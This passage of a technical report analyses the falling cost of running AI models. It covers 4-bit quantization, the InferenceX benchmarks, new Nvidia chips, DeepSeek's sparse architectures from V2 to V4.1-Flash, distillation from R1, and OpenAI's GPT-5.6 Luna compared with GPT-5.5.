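A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the usual floating-point format, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. A model's weights are mostly much smaller than these, so the software divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block. To recover a weight, it multiplies the stored value by its block's scale.

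If the largest weight in a block is 0.6, the scale is 0.1, because 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. A weight of 0.11 is then rounded to 0.1, a small error, but a weight of 0.02 is rounded to 0. In a block where the largest weight is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, and a weight of 0.02 is stored exactly. One large weight reduces the precision of its whole block, so smaller blocks limit how many weights it affects, but they also need more scales. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits.

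DeepSeek trained V3, the model that it turned into R1, largely with 8-bit arithmetic and block scaling. For R1, 8 bits is therefore the original format, and only the step to 4 bits is a real compression. The memory needed for its 671 billion parameters is simple to calculate:

| Format | Bits per parameter, with scales | Memory | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 1,342 GB | |
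| 8-bit | 8 | 671 GB | 2-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.5 | 377 GB | 1.8-fold |
| 3-bit, with the same scales | 3.5 | 294 GB | 1.3-fold |
| 2-bit, with the same scales | 2.5 | 210 GB | 1.4-fold |

The table omits the memory used by scale factors at 8 bits, which is a tiny share of the total because DeepSeek uses much larger blocks at that precision. Actual 4-bit versions are somewhat larger than 377 GB because companies leave the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

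A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of memory. R1 doesn't fit at 8 bits per weight, but at 4.5 bits it leaves 263 GB for KV caches and everything else. But the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it must convert the weights to a longer format before using them. Storing the weights in 4-bit format therefore saves memory and bandwidth on the H100, but no arithmetic. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, including the B200 and GB200, can calculate with 4-bit numbers directly.

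Running R1 at 4 bits seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly. Nvidia reported that R1-0528 scored 80% on GPQA Diamond and 91% on the 2024 AIME in Nvidia's own 4-bit format, compared with 81% and 89% in the original 8-bit format. Both differences could easily be chance. Patel and colleagues found very slightly lower scores at 4 bits on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but they warn that this test is too easy to show much. Developers also often tune their quantized models on such popular tests, so the scores can overstate how well the models perform in real use.

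*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of formats on reasoning models, including small ones trained on R1's outputs. Models lost practically no accuracy with 8-bit numbers throughout, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic. At lower precision, accuracy could drop considerably, especially on hard problems and in small models. The quantized models didn't write longer answers, which could have cancelled the savings.

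Developers can reduce the loss further by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work once rounded. But this changes the weights, so the result is strictly speaking a new model. A laboratory under a capability hold would need permission to do some training before it could use this method.

Each further cut in precision saves less. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4.5 reduces memory 3.6-fold, but that reduction can't be repeated. Removing two more bits would reduce it another 1.8-fold, but each weight could then take only four values. The scales would stay the same size, as would the KV caches and the traffic between chips unless they were compressed too. If fetching weights takes half the time of a step, halving their size makes the step only 1.33 times as fast.

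### Better software on the same chip

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX, later renamed InferenceX, in October 2025 to track the cost of running R1 and other open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, the benchmark is meant to be vendor-neutral. SemiAnalysis reruns the tests as new software comes out and measures how many tokens each chip produces at different speeds per user. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD help tune the settings, so the results may be better than an ordinary company would get. However, the fixed-length tests use random text and no caching between requests, so a real service with repetitive prompts could be cheaper to run.

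Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, describe hardware as improving in yearly jumps and software as improving all the time. For R1, the results that Patel and colleagues published in February 2026 show that the software gains depended mostly on how new the chip was:

| Chip | Change in tokens per chip | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | almost doubled at the same speed per user | less than two months |
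| Nvidia B200 | doubled at some speeds | about four months |
| Nvidia GB200 | maximum rose 20% | a little over a month |
| Nvidia H200 | no change | four months |

Doubling in four months is equivalent to an 8-fold increase per year, but that pace is unlikely to last a year. The H200 is an older-generation chip, and its software was already close to the hardware's limit. The new chips probably improved so quickly because their software was still immature at launch. If so, software savings for a given model on a given chip would come early and then run out.

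Companies with a product to sell report larger gains. Converge Digest cites an Nvidia figure of up to a 5-fold gain from software on the GB200. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak output of vLLM on the same B200 chips, using a DeepSeek model other than R1. doubleAI's software does the optimization automatically. If AI gets good at this kind of engineering, laboratories may reach each chip's limits sooner, though this would not raise those limits.

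### New chips

New chips have lowered the cost of running R1 much more than recent software has. SemiAnalysis gives these costs per million tokens for the H100 and for GB200 racks, using the cost per hour to a large owner of $1.17 for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200:

| Speed per user | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| Middle | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
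| Highest | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

The ratio grows with speed because the H100 can reach higher speeds only by using smaller batches. At the highest of the three speeds, it could handle only about 16 requests at once, compared with 333 for the GB200. In the February tests, Blackwell chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the older generation at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. The new chips are therefore "65 times cheaper" only for customers who want a speed that the old chips could barely reach.

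Lower precision explains part of the gain. Patel and colleagues report that the GB300 produced up to 100 times as much output per chip as the H100 when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers, and up to 65 times as much when both used 8-bit numbers. If those two maxima are comparable, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raised the GB300's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The connections between chips also affect cost. The B300 and GB300 are nearly the same chip, but Nvidia sells the B300 in groups of eight and the GB300 in groups of 72 with fast links. SemiAnalysis estimates that running R1 at 167 tokens a second per user costs 37 cents per million tokens on the B300 and 14 cents on the GB300. At 240 tokens a second, the costs are almost equal, at 65 and 67 cents, because the batches are too small to need all those links. Spreading experts across chips is a software technique, but much of its benefit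 depends on hardware that can support it, so the savings from software and hardware can't be completely separated.

The fall in cost is much smaller when measured from DeepSeek's own figures. With eight input tokens for every output token, as in the SemiAnalysis tests, and no caching, DeepSeek's costs from February 2025 would average about 16 cents per million tokens. On the GB300, with chip prices from July 2026, the cost was 5.2 cents, a fall of only about 2.2-fold a year, even with newer chips, newer software and 4-bit numbers. The fall at equal speed must have been larger, because GB300 users got 95 tokens a second instead of about 21. But the comparison also mixes rented chips with owned ones, which exaggerates the fall. Still, it suggests that a company that was already running R1 well, and didn't mind slow answers, has saved far less than the comparisons with an H100 at high speed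 imply.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for a chip's memory and connections as well as its arithmetic speed. The index estimates how much work each kind of chip can do on typical inference tasks, in units of one GB300.

Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for running agents, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The index also rates the GB300 at 1.9 times a B300, which agrees in direction with the measured costs for R1. The index uses a model of chip behavior, so it can cover more chips than anyone has tested, but an error in the model would affect all of its ratings.

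At SemiAnalysis's prices, a GB300 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100, so a 25-fold gain per chip is about 13-fold per dollar. The two chips came out roughly three years apart, so the gain is about 2.3-fold a year. The MIT group divided by only 1.43 a year to remove hardware gains. Dividing by 2.3 would lower its estimate for algorithms on GPQA Diamond from 3.2-fold a year to 2-fold. That correction is probably too large for the MIT data, which come from short exam questions rather than long agent sessions and end in autumn 2025, when few hosts could have had GB300s. For agents in 2026, though, hardware may account for much more of the fall in cost than the MIT group estimated.

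The cost of that hardware includes Nvidia's profit, which Patel and colleagues put at 75% of the price. Competition could reduce that profit. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat the GB300 on cost per token for another open-weight model, GLM-5.3. If Nvidia had to halve its prices, running R1 would become cheaper without any change to the model, the software or the chips.

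## DeepSeek's models from V2 to V4: doing less work per token

Better software and chips make each calculation cheaper. A developer who can train a new model can also reduce the number of calculations per token by having the model use only some of its parameters or read only some of the earlier text. Engineers call this sparsity. DeepSeek has relied on it since V2 in 2024 and describes its designs in detail in its technical reports. These savings require training or retraining, so a laboratory that had to keep its weights frozen couldn't add them to an existing model.

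### Eight experts out of 256

A language model is a stack of layers. In most layers, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits them into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three have 256 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A small component called the router makes the choice in each layer:

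1. It compares the numbers that represent the token with a learned list of numbers for each expert, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert process the token.
4. The layer adds up the results, weighting each of the eight by its share of their combined score.

Without some correction, a router can learn to send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then get little training, and their chips sit idle until the overloaded ones finish. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly uses an adjustable bonus for each expert instead. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their results get. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of each overloaded expert by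 0.001 and raises the bonus of each underused expert by the same amount. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.59 for a token. If the first has been overloaded for 20 steps, its bonus has dropped by 0.02, and the token goes to the second.

Some experts may still get more work than others in real use, because users' questions differ from the training data. DeepSeek therefore keeps extra copies of the busiest experts on its servers and updates which ones it copies about every ten minutes.

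### Less arithmetic, but not less memory

V3, like R1, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter, and leaving out the comparisons between tokens, the arithmetic per token is roughly:

- V3: 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations
- a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter: 2 × 671 billion = 1,342 billion operations

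That is an 18-fold difference, but it overstates the saving at a fixed capability level. A well-trained dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3, so a smaller dense model could match V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with dense models that companies have built. It estimates that training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference for all three models, so the ratios also apply to inference. V3 needs about a tenth of Llama's arithmetic but almost two thirds of Qwen's. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed the other open-weight models of its time, but each company used its own training data, so the benchmarks can't show how large a dense model DeepSeek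 would have needed to match V3.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces V3's arithmetic but not its memory needs, because the next token might need any of them. All 671 billion parameters have to be ready. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, points out that V3 needs nearly twice as much memory as GPT-3, even though V3 stores its parameters in 8 bits. V3 does about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, which was a dense model with 175 billion parameters.

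A busy server also has to read most of that memory at every step. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, but other users' tokens use different ones. If the choices were random and even, 32 tokens would together use 64% of the experts, and 100 tokens would use 96%. The server then reads nearly the whole model, though it computes each token with only a small part of it. That is why R1, which has V3's design, needs large batches to run cheaply. DeepSeek originally planned to generate V3's answers on at least 320 chips, with one expert on each chip and 64 of the chips reserved for the shared expert and extra copies.

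A single user gets faster output, because the computer fetches only the active parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues say that a personal computer with a suitable chip can run V2, which has 236 billion parameters and 21 billion active, at nearly 20 tokens a second. Dense models of similar ability typically produce fewer than ten.

### Why long texts cost more

In each attention layer, the model compares the new token with every earlier token to calculate how much weight to give each one. Doubling the length of a text doubles the number of comparisons for its last token and roughly quadruples the total.

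V3's published dimensions imply that one comparison takes about 5 million operations across all layers when the model reads a prompt. By the 15,000th token, the comparisons take as much arithmetic as the 37 billion active parameters, and by the 128,000th they take nearly nine times as much.

The model also has to store information about every earlier token in the KV cache. Each of V3's attention layers has 128 heads, which compare tokens in parallel. In the original form of attention, each head would store a key of 128 numbers, used to judge the token's relevance, and a value of 128 numbers, which carries its content. That would be 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

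V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form and is also used in V3. For each token, a layer stores 512 numbers shared by all the heads, plus 64 that help record the token's position. Learned matrices reconstruct each head's keys and values from the 512 shared numbers. The total of 576 numbers is 57 times smaller than without the compression. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts V2's total at about 0.07 MB per token over its 60 layers.

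Other developers had already cut their caches by letting groups of heads share keys and values, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was smaller. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at 70 KB per token for V3, 328 KB for the Qwen model and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, all at 16 bits per number. A 128,000-token text therefore needs 9 GB with V3 and 66 GB with Llama. Compressing the cache saves memory, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

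### Reading 2,048 earlier tokens

V3.2 cut the number of full comparisons. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, a small component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token a rough score. Full attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores:

| Length of the text so far | Tokens that V3 reads in full | Tokens that V3.2 reads in full | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
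| 16,000 | 16,000 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 128,000 | 128,000 | 2,048 | 62 |

The actual saving is smaller than the ratio, because the indexer still has to score the whole text. It has few heads and works in 8-bit numbers, so each score takes little compute, but the total compute still grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek reports a significant speedup on long texts, but there is little or nothing to save on short ones.

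DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3.1-Terminus, a late version of V3, rather than training it from scratch. It first trained only the indexer, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on 944 billion more tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used for V3. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $340,000, or what DeepSeek spent serving its models over four days in February 2025. The true cost was probably a few times higher, since this training used much longer texts. Even so, a company serving many long requests would recover it quickly. Under a capability hold, somebody would also have to repeat safety testing on the new weights.

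### V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released two V4 models, Pro and Flash, in April 2026. Both merge neighboring tokens before attention reads them (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). About half the layers combine every four tokens into one entry, which gives 250,000 entries for a million-token text, and then read only the best 1,024 (Pro) or 512 (Flash). Most of the others combine every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries, about 7,800 for the same text. The layers also read the last 128 tokens unmerged, because recent tokens usually matter most.

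The saving over V3.2 depends heavily on the length of the text. The figures for a million tokens are DeepSeek's estimates, and the short-text figures compare the numbers of active parameters:

| Compared with V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token, short text | about 130% | about 35% |
| Arithmetic per token, 1 million tokens | 27% | 10% |
| KV cache, 1 million tokens | 10% | 7% |

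V4-Pro does more arithmetic than V3.2 on short texts because it has more active parameters. The comparison at a million tokens is somewhat artificial, since DeepSeek built V3.2 for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

The next model, V4.1-Flash, came out in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model that uses 8 billion parameters per token to process the prompt and 16 billion to generate output. The lower 20 layers process the prompt, and their output supplies the long-range keys and values for the upper 20, so most prompt tokens never pass through the upper half. This halves the work of processing a prompt, which suits agents because they process far more tokens than they generate.

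Groups of layers in V4.1-Flash also share one cache, and the model stores most of it in 4-bit numbers. The part that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. V3 would need 70 GB for the same number of tokens at 16 bits per number, which is 79 times as much. Using fewer bits per number accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and the design accounts for the remaining factor of 22.

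| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% | 69 KB |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 70 KB |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | about 5 KB |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | about 3.6 KB |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion (8 billion to read) | 2.9% | 0.9 KB |

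The cache figures for V2 and V3 assume 16-bit numbers, while the later models use numbers with fewer bits. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026 and has said V4.1-Pro will follow, but it had not released V4.1-Pro by mid-November.

Later models have little arithmetic left to save on long texts. DeepSeek estimates that V4.1-Flash does only a quarter more arithmetic per written token after a million tokens of text than after 4,000. Removing that increase completely would save at most a fifth of the arithmetic per token at a million tokens.

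### What sparser models lose

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of accuracy when it added sparse attention to V3.1-Terminus. Chatbot Arena voters rated the old and new models about equally, and the new one scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. This is close to a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek used the same kind of data and the same final training for both models. But the new model was trained on an extra 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a small loss.

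The evidence on very long texts is less clear. V4's ability to find information is steady up to 128,000 tokens, then declines noticeably. On a retrieval test with a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 and V4-Flash 78.7, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with full attention can also get worse as texts get longer, so these scores don't show how much of V4's decline comes from merging and skipping tokens.

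Having fewer parameters has a clearer cost. These are the scores of the two V4 models with as much thinking as they allow:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT, a mathematics competition | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks on a computer's command line | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, short factual questions | 34.1 | 57.9 |

Flash nearly matches Pro in mathematics but scores far lower on factual questions, and thinking doesn't make up the difference. Pro scored 45.0 on the factual questions without thinking. DeepSeek attributes this gap to Flash's smaller size, but Flash has fewer total parameters and fewer active ones, so the comparison can't show which matters more. Flash also needs a larger thinking budget to keep up with Pro on reasoning, so it saves less per question than per token.

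V4.1-Flash partly remedies this with lookup tables that hold another 196 billion parameters. The model uses the last two to four tokens to look up an entry, which takes hardly any arithmetic. The software can fetch the entry in advance from a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips. DeepSeek still reports that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge.

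Adding more experts also makes a model harder to serve. V4-Pro uses 6 of its 384 experts for each token, so an average expert handles one token in 64, half the share in V3. The batch therefore has to be twice as large to keep each expert as busy as in V3. A company with too few users would pay for the extra memory without being able to fill the batches.

Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek had no serious trouble with V3, but V4's training error repeatedly jumped. The company traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Capping those values and choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters both helped, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why.

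None of this shows how sparse a model can usefully be. Pro and Flash differ in size as well as sparsity. Finding the limit would take a series of models with the same number of active parameters and the same training data but different numbers of experts.

### How much of the price change comes from design

The design most plausibly explains the drop in the price of cached input, meaning text that the model has already processed and can reload. DeepSeek (2026) links V4.1-Flash's lower prices to its more efficient architecture. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai's article *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, reports that the price of cached input fell by 60%. The cache that DeepSeek keeps on disk or in ordinary server memory had shrunk to about an eighth of its previous size, so the design could easily account for that cut.

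DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash now costs $0.003 per million tokens of cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output at off-peak times, and twice as much at busy times, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). The agent in the earlier example, with 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, sends 2.45 million cached tokens and 100,000 new ones. The cached tokens cost 0.7 cents at the new off-peak price, compared with 1.8 cents before the cut, and the new tokens cost 1.5 cents.

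Output prices follow the design much less closely. Digital Applied, a web agency, lists V4-Flash's launch price in April as $0.28 per million output tokens. V4.1-Flash has only 23% more active parameters when generating output, yet it costs more than twice as much off-peak and more than four times as much at busy times. Customers may be paying for a better model, or DeepSeek may be short of chips. The company says it charges more at busy times to balance demand, which suggests capacity is at least part of the reason.

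A model's price can also change a lot while its design stays the same. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at a 75% discount, charging $0.87 per million output tokens instead of $3.48. Comparing prices during and after the promotion would show a fourfold increase for the same model.

Training changed along with the design. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the V4 models on about 32 trillion and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. Before their final training, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. DeepSeek credits the design, better data and better training together, and doesn't say how much each contributed. New serving software also ran the V4 models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternative software did on ordinary requests, a gain that came from the code rather than from sparsity.

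The design probably explains most of the fall in DeepSeek's own costs for long agent sessions, because the savings follow directly from reading fewer tokens and storing less about each one. Attention was never a large part of the cost of short questions, so the saving there comes from needing fewer active parameters for the same score. Better training data may have contributed as much to that reduction as the experts did.

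## Small models trained to match larger ones

A sparse model uses less computation per token, but a developer can often save more by training a small model. However, it is hard to make a small model good enough. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). The student has new weights, so a laboratory can use distillation if it has to stay at a fixed capability level, but not if it has to keep its weights frozen.

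### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method uses only the teacher's written answers. The developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, usually discards the wrong answers, and trains the student to predict each token of the remaining ones. This is the same as ordinary training on text, except that a model wrote the text.

A second method uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a written answer shows only the one it picked. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students to match all the probabilities. In their usual setting, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) for each token is

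loss = −Σₐ *p*(*a*) × ln *q*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *a*, *q*(*a*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "big" 70%, "large" 25% and "red" 5%. A student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.75, the lowest possible. A student that gives each word a third has a loss of 1.10, and one that gives "big" 98% and the others 1% each has a loss of 1.40. So the student learns that "large" would also have been a reasonable choice, which it could not learn from a single answer containing "big". The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which usually means having its weights.

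Both methods train the student on text that it didn't write. When the student later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a kind of text that it never saw in training. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the answer and the teacher score every token. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, average this loss over the tokens of the student's answer:

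loss = Σₐ *q*(*a*) × ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

The loss is high when the student assigns a high probability to a token and the teacher assigns it a low one at the same point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole answer, but this method gives the student feedback on each token.

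### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used the first method in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to train six existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. These are the percentages they got right on a single attempt:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
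|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

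The 14-billion-parameter student keeps more than 80% of R1's score on all three tests. It needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The 32-billion student needs almost as much arithmetic as R1, and the 70-billion student needs almost twice as much. Both of these larger students need less memory than R1. At 8 bits per parameter, the 32-billion student fits on one H100 chip, while R1 doesn't fit on eight. A company with enough users to fill R1's large batches might therefore save little by switching to the 32-billion student.

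A single benchmark score can be misleading. The smallest student model, which could fit on a phone, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it was far behind on science questions and about half as good at programming.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, for more than 10,000 steps:

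| How DeepSeek trained the 32-billion model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

A small model seems able to learn a style of reasoning that it would struggle to find by trial and error. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on even smaller models mostly failed, because the models' answers became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did reach 22.3% on AIME through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a version with ordinary instruction training, but the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5%.

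The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1. DeepSeek calls distillation economical, which is true for anyone who already has the teacher model. The company also thinks that going beyond the best existing models may still take larger models and more reinforcement learning. But the students' scores understate what small models could do in 2025, because DeepSeek didn't add reinforcement learning after distillation, even though it expected reinforcement learning to help a lot.

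On-policy distillation has since become common. Tang and Yang name Gemini and Qwen among the model families that use it. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites the technical report for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model that combines the method with reinforcement learning across several subjects. The gains are not always large. In Tang and Yang's test on competition mathematics, the method added 6.47 percentage points.

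### When a teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teacher and student models ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured how well each student predicted ordinary web text and compared the result with that of a same-sized model trained without a teacher.

Whether distillation was worthwhile depended largely on who paid for the teacher. Suppose a developer wants to train a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with 10 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes two. The costs, in units of 10²¹ operations, are:

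- training the student: 0.6
- having the teacher read the same text to supply its probabilities: 2
- training the teacher on 200 billion tokens, if it doesn't exist yet: 12

If the teacher already exists, the total is 2.6, enough to train the student without a teacher on 4.3 times as much text. If the developer has to train the teacher first, the total is 14.6, enough for 24 times as much text. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gave a better model when the teacher's training counted toward the budget for a single student. Distillation gave a better model when the student's budget was modest and the teacher either already existed or would have other uses.

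With enough data or compute, ordinary training caught up with distillation, even when the teacher's compute was not counted. A student trained on enough text can learn everything its size allows, whereas a distilled student is also limited by its teacher. Larger students needed more data or compute for ordinary training to catch up.

As the teacher model improved, the student improved up to a point and then got worse. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected how well the teacher predicted text, and weak students found a strong teacher's probabilities harder to imitate. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with reasoning, where small students learned more from a weaker teacher's short explanations than from a leading model's long ones. The best teacher for a very small model may therefore be a medium-sized one.

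These results come from predicting web text, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to students that learn reasoning from a finished model. The point about cost should still hold, because an AI company that has already trained a flagship model for its customers pays only to run it as a teacher.

### GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. That was a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. Luna is an example of a cheap model nearly matching an expensive one, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it made Luna. The short training section in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions varied data and reinforcement learning for the whole GPT-5.6 family but no teacher model. Luna could be distilled from Sol, the flagship released on the same day, but nothing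 public confirms this.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, has scores for both models on a wide range of tests. Leaving out one finance test with incomplete results, Luna is ahead on 15 of 38 results and behind on 23. A selection shows how much the gap varies:

| Test | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, computer-aided design | 63.1% | 44.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | 50.3% | 46.9% |
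| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| FrontierMath, hardest problems | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| ExploitBench, exploiting software flaws | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| Recall from texts of 256,000–512,000 tokens | 41.3% | 81.5% |
| Recall from texts of 512,000–1 million tokens | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| GraphWalks, tracing links through texts of 1 million tokens | 51.2% | 45.4% |

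In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) counted nine wins and 14 losses for Luna across 23 of these benchmarks, nearly the same proportion. Kaliaperumal also argues that Luna wins on economically valuable work, with seven wins out of ten on professional and agent tasks. OpenAI's full tables are less favorable, because Luna is also one or two points behind on command-line work, web browsing, computer use and calling software tools. Gaps that small would hardly matter to most buyers, given the difference in price.

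On the recall test, a model has to pick out the right one of several similar passages in a very long text, and Luna succeeds about half as often as GPT-5.5. Luna beats GPT-5.5 at tracing links through long texts, so it is not weak with them in general. A company that tested Luna only on science questions would have found it an almost perfect substitute for GPT-5.5, but would have been badly disappointed if its work involved finding one clause among thousands of pages of contracts.

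The same problem affects measures of AI research. Luna scores 41.9% and GPT-5.5 scores 41.7% on OpenAI's index of progress toward AI that improves itself, which combines several tests. But Luna is behind on three of the four individual tests OpenAI lists. It scores 22.4% against GPT-5.5's 29.3% at writing efficient code for AI chips, and 29.6% against 38.8% on PostTrainBench Lite, a test of improving another model. A laboratory that replaced GPT-5.5 with Luna because of the index would get many more agents for its money, but each would be worse at some of the work the laboratory needed.

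Token prices also overstate how much Luna saved at launch. OpenAI said Luna cost less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on browsing tasks for nearly the same performance, whereas its token prices were five times lower. Luna may have needed more tokens to finish a task.

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits improvements to the company's models, its serving software and the tools around them. It quantifies only two recent gains, a 20% lower serving cost and over 15% more efficient token generation. Even if those gains were separate and both applied to Luna, they would lower the cost by only about 30%. The rest of the cut must come from savings that OpenAI didn't quantify, or from a smaller margin. OpenAI says that at the new price, Luna matches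 the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, close to Epoch AI's average of 13-fold.

### New skills, old facts

Small models could fall short on unfamiliar work because they may not know enough or may not be able to combine what they know in new ways. Tang and Yang tested these two possibilities separately for on-policy distillation. They invented 25 "facts", each a table of 100 random entries that a model could only memorize, and taught a student model 20 of them. The student also learned to solve chains of calculations in which each step used the previous result, but it could not solve branching problems, where it had to keep one result while working out another and then combine the two.

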